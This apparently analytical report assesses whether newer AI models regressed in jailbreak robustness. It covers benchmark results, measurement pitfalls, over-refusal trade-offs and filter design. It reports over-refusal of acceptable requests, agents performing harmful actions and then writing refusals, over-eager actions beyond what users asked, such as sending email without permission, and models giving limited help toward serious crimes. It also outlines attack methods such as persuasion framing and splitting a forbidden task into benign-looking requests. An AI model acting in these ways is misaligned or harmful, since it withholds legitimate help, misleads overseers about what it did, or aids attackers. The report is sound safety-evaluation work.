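| Older → newer model | Harm score, plain | Refusals, plain | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.7% → 13.5% | 76.1% → 85.2% | 52.8% → 68.7% | 25.7% → 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro → Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% → 15.7% | 75.5% → 78.4% | 23.3% → 56.1% | 42.3% → 3.5% |
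| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o mini | 62.2% → 62.5% | 0.8% → 22.0% | 62.0% → 68.8% | 0.4% → 2.3% |

All three newer models refused more requests than their predecessors when no jailbreak was used. With the jailbreak template, however, the newer Claude and Gemini models refused less often and did more harm. Claude's harm score under the jailbreak also rose on a separate set of tasks that the testers kept private, from 54.2% to 68.9%.

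Greater skill accounts for part of these increases. On the jailbroken tasks that it did not refuse, Claude's score rose from 70.4% to 81.9%, and its score on harmless versions of the tasks rose similarly, from 73.6% to 82.0%. Greater skill accounts for a little over half of Claude's increase in harm, and fewer refusals account for the rest. For Gemini, fewer refusals account for between 15 and 23 of the 33 points, depending on which change is calculated first. GPT-4o mini refused slightly more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the jailbreak, so its higher harm score reflects skill alone.

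These results come from a single template, which may suit the newer models. BrowserART offers some evidence of the same pattern in Claude, since the human rewrites led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attempt 70 tasks and the older Claude 3 Opus to attempt 40. But Opus was the larger model in its generation, so Sonnet is not its direct successor.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has the closest comparison for current models. Direct attacks, made through the user's own prompt, succeeded 29.2% of the time against GPT-5.4. Against GPT-5.2, they succeeded 20.3% of the time in one agent framework and 22.8% in another. This gap of six to nine points could easily be chance if each model faced 100 attacks, but would probably be real with 1,000. A different framework for GPT-5.4 could also account for some of the gap. This is therefore a possible regression, and confirming it would require testing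 both models in the same framework.

*DTap* also reports that GPT-5.1 often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. Testers who read only an agent's final message would count such a run as safe, which could hide a regression or create a false improvement.

Phone agents are also easy to misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that most rarely refused harmful tasks. The models succeeded more often at tasks that look ordinary, such as online fraud. None of the nine is the direct predecessor of another, so the results do not show a trend.

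In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, the company found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the same passage, which adds that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

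"Elevated" could mean higher than in earlier models or higher than in other settings, such as chat. The statement also groups the two models together, so it is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was easier to misuse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did find one change from earlier models, a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. But over-eager behaviour means going beyond what the user wants, for instance by sending an email without permission, which is a different fault from obeying a user who wants to do harm.

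### Prompt injection in successive agents

Replacing the model inside an agent can also change its resistance to prompt injection. The Promptfoo customer's agent, for example, became more vulnerable after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no such change between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. Its browser attacks, which appear to be prompt injections, failed in all 24 episodes with each model. With so few episodes, either model's true attack success rate could still be as high as 14%.

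## How a measurement can create or hide a regression

Two tests can rank the same two models differently on jailbreak robustness, because the attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Scoring errors distorted the first Gemma results, grading errors made GPT-5.2 Instant appear to fail more often than it did, and a newer attacker may have raised the rate for Fable 5.1. Most such errors can either raise or lower the measured rate, so a flawed test can also hide a real regression.

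### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say a fair comparison requires conceptual coherence (the ASRs estimate probabilities that are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each estimate is accurate).

To define the probability that an attack succeeds, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests an attacker would make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries. The judge only approximates the first of these, and the test prompts the second. A significance test deals with chance variation between samples, so it cannot show that the judge was biased or that the two tests measured different things. Readers often cannot check for these problems either, because many papers define their attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously. Even the original testers can rarely correct a mismatch later unless they kept detailed logs.

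The two conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A comparison that fails one of them can still get the direction of the change right if the difference is much larger than the error could plausibly produce. This is true for persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, even though the attacker changed.

### Unequal numbers of tries

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

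- in 10 tries, 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%
- in 100 tries, 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%

A tester who gave the old model 10 tries per request and the new one 100 would record a 54-point rise in attack success rate even if the two models were equally robust.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating requests can raise the measured success rate even without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' study to a small Llama 2 model. Chu and colleagues had recorded a 31% success rate with one try per request. With 50 tries per request and a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, close to the 88% that the best jailbreak reached in the original study. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

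Testing both models with the same number of tries can still hide a regression if that number is badly chosen. Suppose an attack's chance of success per try doubles from 5% on the older model to 10% on the newer one. After 100 tries, the attack will have succeeded more than 99% of the time against either model, and the two will look equally weak.

Testing each prompt only once can hide a regression. Suppose the old model always complies with 10% of the prompts and never with the rest, while the new model complies with every prompt 10% of the time. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on one try. After ten tries per prompt, counting any compliance as a success, the old model's ASR is still 10%, but the new model's is about 65%. Reporting the ASR after one, ten and a hundred tries would reveal the difference.

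Testers also need to agree on what counts as a try, since one automated attack can send many prompts. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives each attack the same maximum number of calls to the target and counts calls blocked by the provider's filter toward that limit. In one of its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limit was 20 calls per request and the filter blocked 40.4% of all calls. At that rate, 20 calls produce about 12 answers from the model. If blocked calls didn't count toward the limit, the attacker would get extra tries against the model with the stricter filter.

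### Different attackers

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* measured the effect of the attacker across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using TAP, PAIR, PAP and a fourth attack that spreads a request over several messages. For a given target, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the attacker's capability increased relative to the target's. Attacks worked well when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and much less well when the target was more capable.

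Switching to a stronger attacker model can make a newer model look less robust than its predecessor when it isn't. Keeping an old attacker can hide a real regression, because a more capable model may resist that attacker better even if its safety training is no stronger, and real attackers can switch to newer models.

The effect of a better attacker is hard to correct for because it depends on the starting ASR. If the ASR follows a logistic curve as the attacker improves, an improvement that raises it from 50% to 73% would raise it from 5% to about 12.5%, more than doubling it even if the target model is unchanged.

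More capable targets had lower ASRs in the study, apart from four early Llama models that were unusually robust for their ability. But many of the targets were also more capable than every attacker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, reports a much weaker link in a competition between human attackers, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. One possible explanation is that the newer models had become too capable for the automated attackers but not for the human ones.

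The clearest check is to run both the old and the new attacker against both models. If the newer model has a higher ASR against both attackers, the change of attacker did not create the regression.

Stored prompts can also favour a model if testers found them by attacking a different one. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than its own o3 on conversations designed to make a model disobey its system prompt. Human testers had developed those conversations against OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected its models to be at a disadvantage.

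### Changed or uneven judges

Some automatic judges search an answer for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and count it as a jailbreak if they find none. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this does not establish whether the answer contains anything harmful. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongReject in 2024 to address this problem. It uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far the answer complies with the harmful request and how useful it would be. Angell and colleagues adopted it after finding that weaker judges often counted harmless answers as successful jailbreaks.

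A phrase-matching judge would be especially misleading for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to replace many flat refusals with safe partial answers. The judge would count those answers as jailbreaks because they lack standard refusal phrases, so GPT-5 would appear to have regressed.

Language models used as judges make similar mistakes. In the 2025 cross-test, OpenAI used a version of StrongReject with 60 questions and about 20 variations of each. The automatic grader scored the two Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to the grader, which often marked an answer as harmful when the model had redirected the request instead of bluntly refusing. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also scored lower, and their weakness was clear despite the errors.

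Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of a judge's errors as a formula:

measured ASR = (share of harmful answers caught × true ASR) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true ASR))

When few attacks succeed, nearly all the answers are harmless, so false alarms have a large effect on the measured ASR. Suppose two models each have a true ASR of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. If it wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless answers and 4% of the new model's, the measured ASRs are 5.5% and 8.3%, an apparent regression caused entirely by the judge's errors.

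People can check the judge's accuracy by labeling a random sample of each model's answers, including some that the judge passed as harmless. The tester can then use the judge's error rates for each model to estimate the true attack success rate (ASR) from the measured one. Small samples would leave this estimate uncertain, particularly when the judge's false-alarm rate is close to the measured ASR.

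### Reasoning settings

Many recent models can reason before they answer, and users or developers can often turn this on or off. OpenAI found that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, generally resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason first.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The models had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, while the prompts tried to persuade them to reveal it. Part of the gap could come from differences between the two models rather than from reasoning. The answer to a maths problem is also harmless, so the test measured how well a model keeps to its instructions under pressure, which is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

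An independent researcher's test of a single jailbreak template gives more direct evidence. The researcher combined the template with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks and tried the resulting prompts on 23 models, with reasoning both on and off where possible. The table shows the ASRs for two generations of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
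|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |

The newer model, K3, was far more robust than K2.5 whether both had reasoning on or both had it off. But a tester who compared K2.5 with reasoning on and K3 with reasoning off would have measured 23.5% and 20%, and missed almost all of the improvement. If the improvement had been slightly smaller, the same mistake would have produced a false regression.

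Turning reasoning on did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro more resistant to the template, and the model used the extra reasoning to write more detailed harmful answers. Gemini 3 and 3.1 resisted better with reasoning on. Because the effect of reasoning can change between generations, testing an older and a newer model with reasoning off would not show how they compare with it on. These results come from one template and one run per setting, and other jailbreaks may give a different pattern.

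### System prompts

A system prompt that does not mention safety can change a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models against three automated attacks. They wrote each jailbreak for a model with no system prompt, then sent it unchanged to the same model with each of five system prompts describing a personality, such as extraverted or conscientious.

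The largest change was in Llama 2 7B, where a system prompt with the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same personality raised another attack's success rate by only four points and left the third unchanged. The most protective personality made Llama 3.1 8B safer, cutting one attack's success rate from 54% by default to 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every system prompt.

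In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities had a higher ASR than the default. Chance alone would produce 17 or 18 such combinations, because a default no different from the personalities would have the highest ASR about one time in six. The size of the changes is better evidence that system prompts matter. The attacks had also been written for the default, which should have made them less effective with the personalities.

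In a second experiment, Park and colleagues used 15 role prompts of the kind users share. The ASR was 14% by default and ranged from 4% to 64% with the role prompts. All seven models in the main experiment are small and fairly old, and newer commercial models may be more stable.

A tester who runs two models without a system prompt may therefore rank them differently from a company that uses them with its own system prompt. Running both models with several ordinary system prompts would show whether the newer one is worse in general or only in the setting the tester chose. Where the instructions are placed can matter too. In the tutor test, moving them to a separate developer message raised GPT-4.1's score to more than 75%.

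### The model and the product

Developers sometimes switch off deployed safeguards for a safety test, as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes for the cross-test. This is reasonable for comparing the models themselves, but the results may not match what users experience.

Suppose a new model gives harmful answers to 15% of attacks, up from 10% for the old model, but the company also improves its output filter so that it blocks 80% of those answers instead of 60%. The share of attacks that get a harmful answer past the filter would fall from 4% to 3%, so a test of the product alone would show an improvement and hide the model's regression. That regression would still matter to anyone who uses the model without the filter or finds a way past it.

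Comparing the old model with its safeguards to the new model without them can create a false regression. Testing both models with and without safeguards would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. Outside testers can at least record which answers a filter blocked, if the developer's software reports this.

### The mix of harmful requests

Developers protect their models much more heavily against some kinds of misuse than others. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to the extra work companies do on the most dangerous subjects.

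For comparison, the team took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another, with six months between the two releases. Changing the subject of the requests can therefore make nearly as much difference as changing the model. Davies calls attack time a rough measure. It also depends on the attackers' skill and on whether they already know a suitable jailbreak, as they did for the model that took ten minutes.

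The overall attack success rate (ASR) can rise even when a new model improves in every category, if the mix of requests changes between tests. In an invented example, biological requests make up half of the first test and a tenth of the second.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on biological requests | 1% | 0.5% |
| ASR on other requests | 20% | 18% |
| Share of biological requests in the test | 50% | 10% |
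| Overall ASR | 10.5% | 16.3% |

Reporting each category separately prevents this error. The tester can also recalculate both overall rates with the same proportions.

The tester's choice of request mix affects the comparison even when every model gets the same mix. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests, so the largest counts about 21 times as much as the smallest in the overall ASR. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three Claude models on misinformation, so a test limited to that subject would have shown an improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

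### Greater skill at equal willingness

A jailbreak succeeds only if the model complies with the request and is capable of carrying it out. Suppose an old and a new model each comply with 20% of attacks, but the old one gives a usable harmful answer in 40% of those cases and the new one in 70%. The attack success rate (ASR) then rises from 8% to 14% only because the new model is better at the task. Judges that reward useful answers, such as StrongReject, will register the increase, but a judge that only checks for refusals will not.

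Poor understanding can also protect a model by accident. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted some requests in less common languages, apparently because they did not understand them. A successor that reads those languages better could lose this protection even with equally good safety training.

Such an increase still counts as a jailbreak regression because attackers get more harmful help, but it does not show that safety training has weakened. Testers can distinguish greater skill from weaker safety training in chat, as AgentHarm did for agents, by applying the same disguise or language to harmless questions. If the new model's scores on those questions rise by a similar proportion, greater skill is the likely cause.

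### Training on known attacks

A model trained to refuse well-known jailbreaks may have become weaker against others, and a test made up mostly of well-known ones will hide the regression. Suppose 80% of the test prompts use well-known jailbreaks, the rest use unfamiliar ones, and the old model has an ASR of 10% on both. If the new model's ASR is 2% on the well-known jailbreaks and 20% on the unfamiliar ones, its overall ASR is 5.6%. The new model seems more robust because the overall ASR fell by almost half, even though unfamiliar jailbreaks now succeed twice as often.

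In the 2025 cross-test, both Claude models largely resisted older attacks, such as prompts that assign an unrestricted persona, but were much more vulnerable to newer ones that framed requests as questions about history. Training on the older prompts might explain the difference, but OpenAI does not report whether Anthropic had done this. A test set dominated by old persona prompts would have made the models look more robust than they were.

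Stored prompts can also stop working just because the new model is different. Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models and found that jailbreaks carried over more reliably between models that represented ordinary text in similar ways. A successor with a new architecture may therefore resist prompts developed against the old model without being more robust to attacks written for the new one.

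Fresh attacks on each model, reported separately from the known prompts, would expose both problems.

### Chance

Suppose a tester sends the same number of prompts to each of two models, once each, and the ASR rises from 5% to 8%. For *n* prompts per model, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ *n*]

| Prompts per model | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
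|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 points | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 points | 3.9 |

With 200 prompts per model, two equally robust models would differ by at least three points by chance about one time in five. With 2,000, this would happen roughly once in 10,000 comparisons. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a difference of about two standard errors, which a three-point rise reaches at around 520 prompts per model. The tester would need about 1,050 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise.

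The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. When both models receive the same prompts, a paired test such as McNemar's can often detect a smaller difference.

A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts and scored them with StrongReject. For most prompts, the scores did not vary. But about a quarter of the prompts had scores at least 0.75 apart, and nearly one in five received both the lowest and highest possible scores.

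With only one answer per prompt, a tester can easily mistake random variation in the answers for a change in the model. Suppose a fifth of the jailbreak prompts work half the time and the rest never work. Running the same model twice would then give different results for about 10% of the prompts. Testing the old model twice is a useful check because it shows how large a difference can appear without a new version.

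Generating several answers per prompt reduces this variation but does not replace testing more prompts. Ten answers to each of 200 prompts still cover only 200 requests, which may not represent everything an attacker might ask.

Comparing many categories also makes false alarms more likely. If two models are equally robust, 11 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one significant difference 43% of the time. The tester can use a stricter threshold or repeat the test on the categories that appear to have changed.

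### The main reported regressions

The table shows the results of these checks for the main reported regressions. It leaves out the mix of harmful requests, which does not appear to have changed in any of the comparisons. "Unclear" means the published details are not enough to tell.

| Reported regression | Same tries and attacker | Same judge | Same settings and safeguards | More than chance | Assessment |
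|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5, Ford and colleagues | Yes | No, new raters | Unclear | Yes | Probably real |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 on pictures, Ford and colleagues | Yes | No, new raters | Unclear | Yes | Uncertain above mild harm |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1, persuasion | No, newer attacker | Yes | No, filters changed | Yes | Probably real, size unknown |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1, tree search | No, newer attacker and scorer | Yes | No, filters changed | Yes | Uncertain |
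| Gemma 2 → Gemma 3, Mitra | Yes | Yes, but error-prone | Yes | Yes on plain requests, unclear for the search | Probably real |
| GPT-5.1 Instant → GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI | Yes | Yes, but with known errors | Unclear | Unclear | Probably real |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI | Unclear, test still changing | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Uncertain |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5, SPLX | Unclear | Unclear, composite score | Unclear | Unclear | Weak evidence |
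| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6, 0DIN | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably real |
| Newer Google and OpenAI image generators, White Circle | Unclear, fresh searches | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Claude 3 → 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 → 1.5 Pro as agents, AgentHarm | Yes, one template | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably real, partly greater skill |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 as agents, *DTap* | Unclear | Unclear | No, different framework | Unclear | Uncertain |

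## Fewer refusals as a cause

Several of the models that became easier to jailbreak also refuse less often than their predecessors. Developers reduce refusals because models often turn down acceptable requests. Refusing less can also let through more disguised harmful requests, and some releases did give more harmful answers as refusals fell. But no published experiment shows that refusing less caused the increase, and developers have sometimes cut false refusals with no measured loss of resistance to jailbreaks.

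### Why developers reduce refusals

Over-refusal, or refusing acceptable requests, can drive away a developer's customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time.

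Over-refusal also withholds help from people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries. The August update was meant to restore help with everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms. Anthropic knew the broad filter would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

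### How testers measure over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, an early benchmark for over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 over-refusal prompts, including a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. Both benchmarks need the harmful prompts because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

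*OR-Bench* tested 32 models from eight families. In 2024, the models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally also refused more of the acceptable ones. This correlation is consistent with a trade-off, but the models also differ in many other ways. The toxic prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, so the correlation does not show that reducing over-refusal makes a model easier to jailbreak.

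The Fable 5.1 system card reports newer measurements. Anthropic sent each model acceptable and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first through the API with no system prompt and then with the system prompt from claude.ai. Neither test included the production filters. The table shows the share of acceptable requests each model refused and the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully.

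| Model | Over-refusal, API | Harmful answers, API | Over-refusal, website | Harmful answers, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 3.33% | 1.54% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 3.66% | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.06% | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.33% | 0.34% | 0.47% |

Models that refuse fewer acceptable requests do not consistently give more harmful answers. Through the API, Sonnet 5 refused acceptable requests most often but still gave harmful answers slightly more often than Fable 5. With the website's system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused acceptable requests least often and gave harmful answers at almost the same rate as Fable 5.

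A trade-off does appear within each of the four models, where adding the system prompt reduced harmful answers but raised over-refusal. For Fable 5.1, harmful answers fell by nearly five percentage points, while over-refusal rose by about a third of a point. The weights were the same in both tests, so differences in training cannot explain the change. Instructions that make a model more cautious can therefore prevent many harmful answers with only a small increase in over-refusal, at least on plain requests.

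### A simple threshold model

Reducing over-refusal can help attackers, but it doesn't have to, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold. The scores of acceptable requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of disguised harmful requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The two distributions overlap, so no threshold perfectly separates harmful requests from acceptable ones.

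If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, the two error rates at threshold *t* are:

over-refusal = 1 − Φ(*t*)

harmful requests answered = Φ(*t* − mean score of harmful requests)

| Version of the chatbot | Threshold | Harmful requests | Over-refusal | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | N(2,1) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Higher threshold | 1.5 | N(2,1) | 6.7% | 30.9% |
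| Higher threshold, better separation | 1.5 | N(3,1) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Same threshold, worse separation | 1 | N(1.5,1) | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Raising the threshold for refusal alone cuts over-refusal by more than half but nearly doubles the share of disguised harmful requests the chatbot answers. If new training also makes the chatbot better at recognising disguised requests, both error rates can fall.

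In the last row, harmful answers rise just as much without any change in over-refusal, because the chatbot has become worse at recognising disguised requests. To tell whether a developer made its model too permissive, a tester therefore needs to know whether over-refusal fell as well as whether harmful answers rose.

Tests with easy prompts can miss a change in the refusal threshold. Suppose the scores of openly harmful requests follow N(4,1). Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 increases the share answered only from 0.1% to 0.6%, so a test using only these requests would barely detect the change, even though it has a large effect on disguised requests. Likewise, if the acceptable prompts look completely innocent, with scores following N(−2,1), over-refusal is close to zero at both thresholds.

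### Safe completions

The threshold model allows only two responses, but a real model can also answer part of a request. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason. OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 makes use of partial answers by rewarding responses that are both safe and helpful. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. The policy still calls for a refusal if users state a clear intention to do harm, even when the information they want is general.

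Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment. They used each method to train a version of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training the same. Each version then answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, four times per prompt.

The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On openly malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe overall, but the safe-completion version did slightly worse when the prompts were about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues believe these extra failures were probably less severe, because safe-completion models' unsafe answers were generally less harmful.

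People who weren't shown OpenAI's policy also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and rated a third fewer clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In this experiment, replacing refusals with partial answers made the model more useful without making it less safe overall.

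OpenAI's released models showed larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking scored nine percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and ten points higher on malicious ones. On a set of 620 biology prompts, the share of unsafe answers that could do moderate or high harm fell from 42.7% for o3 to 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on the same biology prompts, so other changes may account for much of GPT-5's advantage there.

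The lower severity fits the Appen results, in which GPT-5 gave a larger number of mildly harmful answers than GPT-4o but fewer seriously harmful ones. Replacing refusals with general information could produce that pattern, particularly when raters do not apply OpenAI's policy.

None of these experiments tested jailbreaks systematically, since the prompts came from ordinary use. An attacker could try to exploit partial answers by starting with an acceptable general question and pressing for more detail. Yuan and colleagues describe this risk and argue that their reward discourages actionable detail. But the reward scores each answer separately, so several answers that each seem safe might still be harmful together.

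SC Media reports that testers at Tenable soon got GPT-5 to give instructions for making a weapon by posing as a student interested in history and gradually asking for more detail. The attack worked despite safe-completion training, but this does not show that the training made it easier.

*ALTSTEER* proposes a more cautious design that doesn't change which requests the model refuses but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. In principle, this could make refusals more useful without giving attackers as much partial help to build on.

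### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI stated the aim of reducing refusals most clearly for GPT-5.3 Instant. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI says users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could answer safely and sometimes sounded preachy, and that the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals". In OpenAI's example, a user wants help calculating an arrow's path over a long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by explaining that it can't help with hitting a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and other details and starts on the calculation.

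The system card published the same day reports more harmful answers to plain requests about sexual content and self-harm. The increase for sexual content did not result from a decision to allow it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model did not support adult content, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus*.

The evidence on self-harm is less clear. In simulated conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell only from 92.0% to 91.1%. OpenAI also found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

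A general increase in willingness to answer should make harmful answers more common in most categories, but the scores on nonviolent crime showed no consistent decline. OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate for either model, so outsiders cannot compare the fall in refusals with the changes in each category. In this release, fewer refusals therefore coincided with some increase in harmful behaviour, but without a jailbreak test, the release provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

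Users found GPT-5.2 Instant too cautious, yet known jailbreaks worked on it more often than on GPT-5.1 Instant, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between refusals and jailbreak robustness. A model can refuse too many acceptable requests and too few disguised harmful ones if it is bad at telling them apart. GPT-5.2 Instant may still have refused less often than GPT-5.1 Instant, but OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to check.

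### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic also promised fewer interruptions with Fable 5.1, but it was referring to interruptions by filters, not refusals by the model itself. The release post lists safeguards, price and data retention among the customer complaints the company wanted to address.

Anthropic advertises a 60% reduction in cybersecurity blocks, which it describes in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% figure does not measure how much more accurate the filter became.

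The model itself also gave more harmful answers. In Anthropic's API tests, which excluded the filters, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, an increase larger than the reported margins of error. Fable 5 had refused only 0.01% of the acceptable requests, so over-refusal could hardly fall. The tests therefore provide no evidence that Anthropic traded safety for fewer false refusals, although harder acceptable prompts might have revealed such a trade.

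Anthropic's reading of the answers suggests a different weakness in Fable 5.1. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details in an answer meant to reduce harm. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Still, they resemble some of the jailbreaks in the AI4I study, which began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, a kind of failure that counting refusals would miss.

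The company's reviewers also found the new model slightly more susceptible than Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, when a prompt made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was more willing to speak as an extremist if the user called the task an academic or historical exercise. This supports Franco's conclusion in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade. Answering more often explained little of the increase in successful persuasion, but more than half of the increase under tree search. The looser cybersecurity filter explains little of either increase, since few of the successful attacks involved cybersecurity.

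### Filters with fewer false alarms

Anthropic's cybersecurity filter is the best-documented case of a developer reducing false refusals without weakening jailbreak resistance. A simple detector first reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags exchanges that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines these more closely, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. The second, more careful check can clear harmless requests that the first would have blocked, which corresponds to better separation in the threshold model.

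Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that tried to get the model to complete tasks such as a ransomware attack in a closed environment. The attacker could make up to 400 calls, learned when the filter blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, even though the new filter blocked much less defensive coding work.

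Outside testers also had little success against Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything that could serve as a weapon, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information on only two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and did not get a complete working exploit from it alone.

In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers divided a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well unaided. But the sessions show that a filter can classify every request correctly and still allow an attacker to assemble something harmful from the answers.

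The evidence for the biology filter is less complete. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block and retrained it on new data based on those rules. The company says the new filter is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and leaves a smaller safety margin. In the threshold model, these changes correspond to better separation and a higher threshold. Anthropic says the filter still generally catches harmful requests, but does not publish the share it misses.

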